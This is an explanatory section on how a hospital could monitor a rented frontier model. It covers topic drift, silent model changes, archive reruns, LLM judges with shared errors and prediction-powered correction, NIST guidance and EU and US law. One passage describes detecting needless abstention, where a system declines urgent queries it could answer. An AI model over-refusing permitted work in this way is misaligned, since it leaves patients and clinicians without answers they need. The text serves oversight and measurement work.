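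## Which failures monitoring would catch in a frontier model

A hospital that uses a general-purpose model usually rents it from a provider, and neither can fully monitor it alone. The provider knows when the model or its software changes, while the hospital knows its own confidence threshold and can find out whether an answer was right.

Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 queries a day, the system answers 600 of them, and the target risk is 5%. A pharmacist checks 50 randomly chosen answers a day, which takes 100 minutes. The table shows what four kinds of monitoring would detect with that workload, and how soon.

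| Failure | Unchecked queries and outputs | Archive rerun | Random checked answers | Checks by topic, including declined queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar topics become more common | Within a day | No | Days to months | Supply each topic's error rate |
| Silent change of model, prompt or serving | Only crude faults | Same day, if the archive covers it | Days to months | Slowly |
| New topic, confidently wrong | Only if the topic is recognizable | No | Rarely | Days, once recognized |
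| Threshold too low from the start | No | Only if the archive resembles current queries | Days to months | Slower, but for each topic |
| Needless abstention on urgent queries | Show the abstentions, not whether they were needless | Partly | No | About ten days |
| Right answers late or missing | Show the backlog | No | Only if experts can settle the answer | Only if experts can settle the answer |

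### Failures that show up without checked answers

A change in the mix of familiar topics is the easiest failure to catch. Suppose the model is wrong in 2% of its answers about routine doses and 12% of its answers about drug interactions. Selective risk is 3% when interactions make up 10% of the answers, and it exceeds the 5% target when they make up more than 30%.

Software can sort the queries by topic and count them, which requires only running a classifier. On a normal day, about 60 of the 600 answers concern interactions. A day with 90 would be four standard deviations above normal, yet selective risk would still be only 3.5%, so the alarm would come well before the hospital missed its target. Random checks are much slower. If risk rises to 6%, the pharmacist needs about 260 checked answers, or five days, for an 80% chance of showing that it is above the old 3%. Showing that it is above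 5% takes about 3,100, or two months. Estimating risk from the topic count assumes that the error rate within each topic has stayed the same, which only checked answers can confirm.

Silent changes to the model or its software are harder to notice. Even without checking whether answers are correct, monitoring can catch crude faults, such as the odd characters and broken code that The Decoder lists among Claude's problems in August and September 2025. Subtler faults can get past a developer's own tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported.

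Anthropic took 34, 15 and 4 days to undo the three Claude Code changes that users complained about in 2026. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic believes the bug that deleted old reasoning also made users reach their usage limits sooner, so monitoring compute usage might have given an earlier warning.

User complaints catch failures that users can see, such as a programming assistant's forgetfulness. A nurse who gets a plausible but wrong dose from the model sees no reason to complain.

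### Rerunning an archive on every version

The best protection against silent changes is to keep a set of past queries with checked answers and rerun it on every new version. The hospital can also rerun it every night, in case the provider changes something without notice.

Small declines are easier to detect when both versions of a model answer the same questions, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends comparing results item by item. If both versions answer the same 500 questions, and 5% of answers change from right to wrong while 2% change from wrong to right, the three-point drop has about a 70% chance of reaching statistical significance. The chance is 20% if the versions answer different questions. Even with the same questions, it falls to about 30% if many answers also flip at random, so that 13% become wrong and 10% become right. Asking each question several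 times reduces that noise.

Experts need to grade only the answers that changed. If a quarter of the answers changed, as in the repeated radiology exam, experts would have 125 to grade, which would take about four hours. The rerun also produces new confidence scores. If the new version tends to give 0.95 where the old one gave 0.85, a hospital using a threshold of 0.9 will release answers it used to withhold. The hospital should therefore recertify the threshold before switching versions.

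Rerunning an archive reveals only the faults that the archive can trigger. The 2026 faults did not affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. A customer who reran an archive through the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code was failing. Even in the affected product, rerunning single questions would not have revealed the memory bug, which occurred only when a session had been idle. The hospital therefore has to run its archive through the system its staff use and include whole conversations, with pauses.

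Archived answers also become outdated. If 5% of the correct answers change each year, about 49 of the 500 will be out of date after two years. A model that answers by the new rules could then score almost ten points lower than one that answers by the old rules. Questions that leak into training data make a new model look better than it is. Each month, the hospital could replace some of the oldest questions with recently checked ones, while keeping enough unchanged to compare model versions.

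Monitoring should also include every past failure. Anthropic did something similar when it reran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused a bug. With access to the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

### Failures that only checked answers reveal

An overall average can hide a new topic on which the model is confidently wrong. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated streams of 1,200 AI answers in which quality fell mildly on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, even when a strong AI judge graded 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic detected the decline with the same amount of grading.

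Suppose the hospital's system answers three questions a day about a newly approved drug, always with 95% confidence, and gets 40% of them wrong. On average, the random sample includes one of these answers every four days and a wrong one every ten. Checking all three answers would take six minutes a day. Over two days, there is a 77% chance that at least two of the six answers will be wrong. If the error rate were 5%, as 95% confidence implies, the chance would be only 3%. A hospital monitoring many topics would need a stricter limit to avoid frequent false alarms.

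This works only if the hospital recognizes the topic. Regulators announce newly approved and withdrawn drugs, so from the first day software can flag any query that names one. That also covers the withdrawn drug, which no statistical test of queries can detect. But a new use for an old drug may not be on any list, and the drug's name would look familiar.

If the threshold was too low from the start, there is no change to detect, so the hospital has to compare errors with the promised rate. If the true rate is 10%, the e-value test described earlier typically raises an alarm after 145 checked answers, which takes three days and about five hours of the pharmacist's time. If the rate is 6%, the test will usually never raise an alarm, because it is designed to detect a rate of 10%. The hospital would have to test for a smaller excess, which would take about two months. Passing the test also doesn't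 rule out a threshold that is much too low for a small topic.

Counting declined queries by topic and hour shows at once when urgent ones are waiting, but not whether the system could have answered them. To detect needless abstention, the system can save the answer it would have given, hidden from staff, and the hospital can compare it with the clinician's answer. The clinician answers the declined query anyway, so most of the extra work is comparing the two answers.

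If the system declines ten urgent queries a day, the hospital has 100 comparisons after ten days. If 95 of the hidden answers were right, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate on such queries is below about 10%. If a delay at night does a fifth as much harm as an error, Chow's rule favours answering whenever the error rate is below 20%, so the threshold was too strict for these queries. The clinician must answer before seeing the hidden answer, because it could influence theirs.

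### Where the right answers come from

Real-world results can be the most convincing evidence, but they often arrive late. If they take 30 days, the system gives 18,000 answers before the first result arrives. If its error rate has risen from 5% to 10%, it makes 900 additional errors in that time. Bad results may also arrive before good ones. A patient who reacts to a drug may return the same day, while confirming that another patient had no reaction takes weeks. The hospital can allow for this by comparing the results for this month's answers with the results it had for earlier answers after the same number of days.

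The hospital can detect late or missing outcomes by counting, every day, the share of answers that still have no outcome after, say, a month. This takes almost no effort. If the outcomes will never arrive, experts have to judge the answers directly.

Expert review is more informative when the sample includes extra cases of rare and dangerous kinds. In Jarmak's example, 2% of items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the sample, one miss changes it by 2.5 points.

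The overall error rate then has to weight each group by its share of all answers. Suppose newborn doses make up 1% of the answers. A pharmacist checks 100 of those and finds ten errors, then checks 100 of the other answers and finds two. The overall rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.1%, although 6% of the checked answers were wrong.

A cheaper source is an automated judge, usually another language model that marks answers right or wrong. Judges make mistakes, so their verdicts need correcting. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this with a small set of human labels. Let f be 1 if the judge marks an answer wrong and y be 1 if the experts do. If the judge grades N answers and both the judge and the experts grade another n, the estimated error rate is

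(average f over the N answers) − (average of f − y over the n answers).

Writing V for variance, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 √( V(f − y)/n + V(f)/N ).

Suppose the judge marks 4% of 10,000 answers wrong. On another 300 answers, the judge marks 12 wrong and experts mark 18 wrong, with ten marked wrong by both. The judge's rate is two points too low, so the corrected estimate is 6%, plus or minus 2.1 points. Using only the experts' 300 labels would give a margin of 2.7 points, and the experts would need to check about 500 answers to reduce it to 2.1.

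That saving requires the judge to disagree with the experts less often than the model is wrong. Otherwise, the simple formula gives a wider interval than the experts' labels alone. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor that shrinks towards zero when the judge is unhelpful.

Using the judge may speed up detection of a decline only modestly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitored a small model answering questions that became harder partway through. At each step, they had one answer with a true label and 15 without. The model's average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the judge and step 530 without it. The delay is partly because the monitor averages risk over the whole period, so good early results partly offset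 the decline.

The human labels must also be recent and cover answers from the model in use. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using labels from one model to correct the judge's verdicts on another led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. A hospital that switches model versions therefore needs new labels before it can trust the corrected error rate.

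### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A judge model marks a wrong answer right if it makes the same factual error as the model it is grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this effect on a large set of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A model acting as judge consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

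Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the researchers' measure, the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors could come from mistakes in the reference answers, which make every good judge look wrong at once. The researchers found that random label errors had little effect on the correlation among weaker open models, but such errors matter less for those models.

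A larger panel of judges can still be unanimously wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. Ambiguous grading rules may explain part of this overlap, since the paper's data could not separate their effect from that of shared training.

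In the new-drug example, the model is wrong 40% of the time. If the judge accepts four-fifths of those wrong answers because it makes the same errors, the measured error rate is only 8%. Human labels can correct the overall estimate, but questions about the drug make up 0.5% of answers, so a random sample of 300 would include only one or two. The corrected overall error rate would be sound, but the failure on the new drug would go undetected. To detect it, experts have to check answers about the drug directly, or the judge needs information the model lacks, such as the current prescribing guide.

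The judge can also change without notice. To tell a worse model from a stricter judge, Li kept 200 answers with fixed human grades and had the current judge regrade one of them for every five new answers. The model under test can't affect those old answers, so a shift in their grades must come from the judge. When one version of Gemini replaced another as judge, this method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 new answers. With 50 fixed answers, regraded a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

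Repeating an ordinary significance test after every answer, a common practice, raised a false alarm in 67–75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's method cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade everything. The fixed answers also need refreshing, because a change in the correct grades can look like a change in the judge.

Even a corrected judge should be used to assess groups of answers, not individual cases. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small changes in wording or the choice of model moved labels by 12 to 85 percentage points. They advise against relying on such labels for high-stakes individual assessments, including clinical diagnosis.

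### What guidance, disclosures and law provide

The US standards agency, NIST, published an overview of monitoring in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. For it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme. The result is six categories of monitoring:

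- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether the service is consistent;
- human factors, or how people and the system interact;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with rules;
- large-scale effects on people.

Checking a confidence threshold falls mainly under functionality monitoring. In that category, Rao and colleagues report that operators lack agreed baselines, reliable ways to detect drift and high-quality correct answers, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. One participant called the measurement of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The open questions they list include how often to monitor, who should do it and whether the effort should depend on risk.

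The document records what practitioners found difficult. It doesn't measure how common the problems are or require anyone to fix them. Its literature search ended in June 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 experiments on judges. A hospital could use it to check whether it has overlooked a kind of monitoring, but would have to find the monitoring methods elsewhere.

Developers' disclosures mostly describe tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the card treats calibration as part of honesty and that the model improved on nearly every honesty measure. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests drawn from real use, but the published comparison covers harmful requests and unnecessary refusals. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish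 reliability across settings.

Test conditions can also differ from ordinary use. Fortune (2026) reports that the scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra were the highest the model achieved at any level of reasoning effort, so a hospital that runs it at lower effort can't assume the same accuracy. Two Stanford researchers told the magazine that the system card did not always explain its evaluations properly. None of these results shows how often answers at each level of confidence are wrong in use, which is what the hospital most needs to know.

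The EU AI Act requires some monitoring after release. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or ten if someone may have died as a result. Organizations that use such systems must monitor them and keep their logs for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an operator has to check which dates apply. Since August 2025 the Act has also required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents.

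EU medical-device law goes further by requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. These reports could reveal that a model is declining before it causes a serious injury. In the United States, manufacturers must generally report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days, and hospitals must report deaths linked to a device within ten working days.

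Whether these rules apply depends largely on what the manufacturer says the product is for. A model sold as a dosing tool may be covered even if the same model is not covered as a general-purpose chatbot that staff consult about doses. Neither the AI Act nor these device rules set a maximum selective risk or require checks at each level of confidence. A threshold that is too low may also go unreported for a long time if nobody connects a patient's injury with the model's answer.

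### Should some topics always go to a person?

One view is that monitored thresholds are enough. A list of topics reserved for clinicians is crude, because it sends them easy questions about a dangerous drug and leaves hard questions about a safe one to the model. Clinicians also make mistakes, and they may read each question less carefully if they get too many routine ones. With good monitoring by topic, the hospital could raise the threshold only for topics where errors became too common.

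The objection is that the threshold depends on the confidence score, which fails on a new topic, and that the monitor can detect this failure only from errors. At a true error rate of 10%, about 14 wrong answers will typically reach the wards before the e-value test raises an alarm, even if the pharmacist checks every answer. If the pharmacist checks one in twelve, as in the example, the number is about 170. Errors on this scale may be tolerable for mild painkillers, but not when they cause overdoses in newborns.

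The hospital can collect evidence without that risk by hiding the model's answers. A clinician answers every question on the reserved topic, while the hospital saves and checks the model's answer. To show an error rate below 1%, the hospital needs 299 right answers in a row. That takes about 100 days at three questions a day, after which the model could start to answer. If the topic comes up only once a week, it takes almost six years, and the provider will have replaced the model many times by then.

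This is a reason to reserve certain topics however confident the model is. If errors would be severe and checked answers arrive more slowly than the model or the medicine changes, a threshold for that topic will be out of date before anyone can certify it. The newborn overdose is such a case. Common questions about blood thinners also have high stakes, but they may not need to be reserved, because the hospital can collect enough checked answers to test a threshold.

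Reserving a topic for a person works only if software recognizes the questions that belong to it. If the filter misses a tenth of the questions about new drugs, only the confidence threshold protects those patients, so the hospital needs both the filter and the threshold. The person also has to be a better source than the model. A junior doctor may know nothing about a drug approved last month, so the question should go to someone who knows the drug, such as a poisons specialist. The hospital should measure how often that person is wrong and how long patients wait for an answer.
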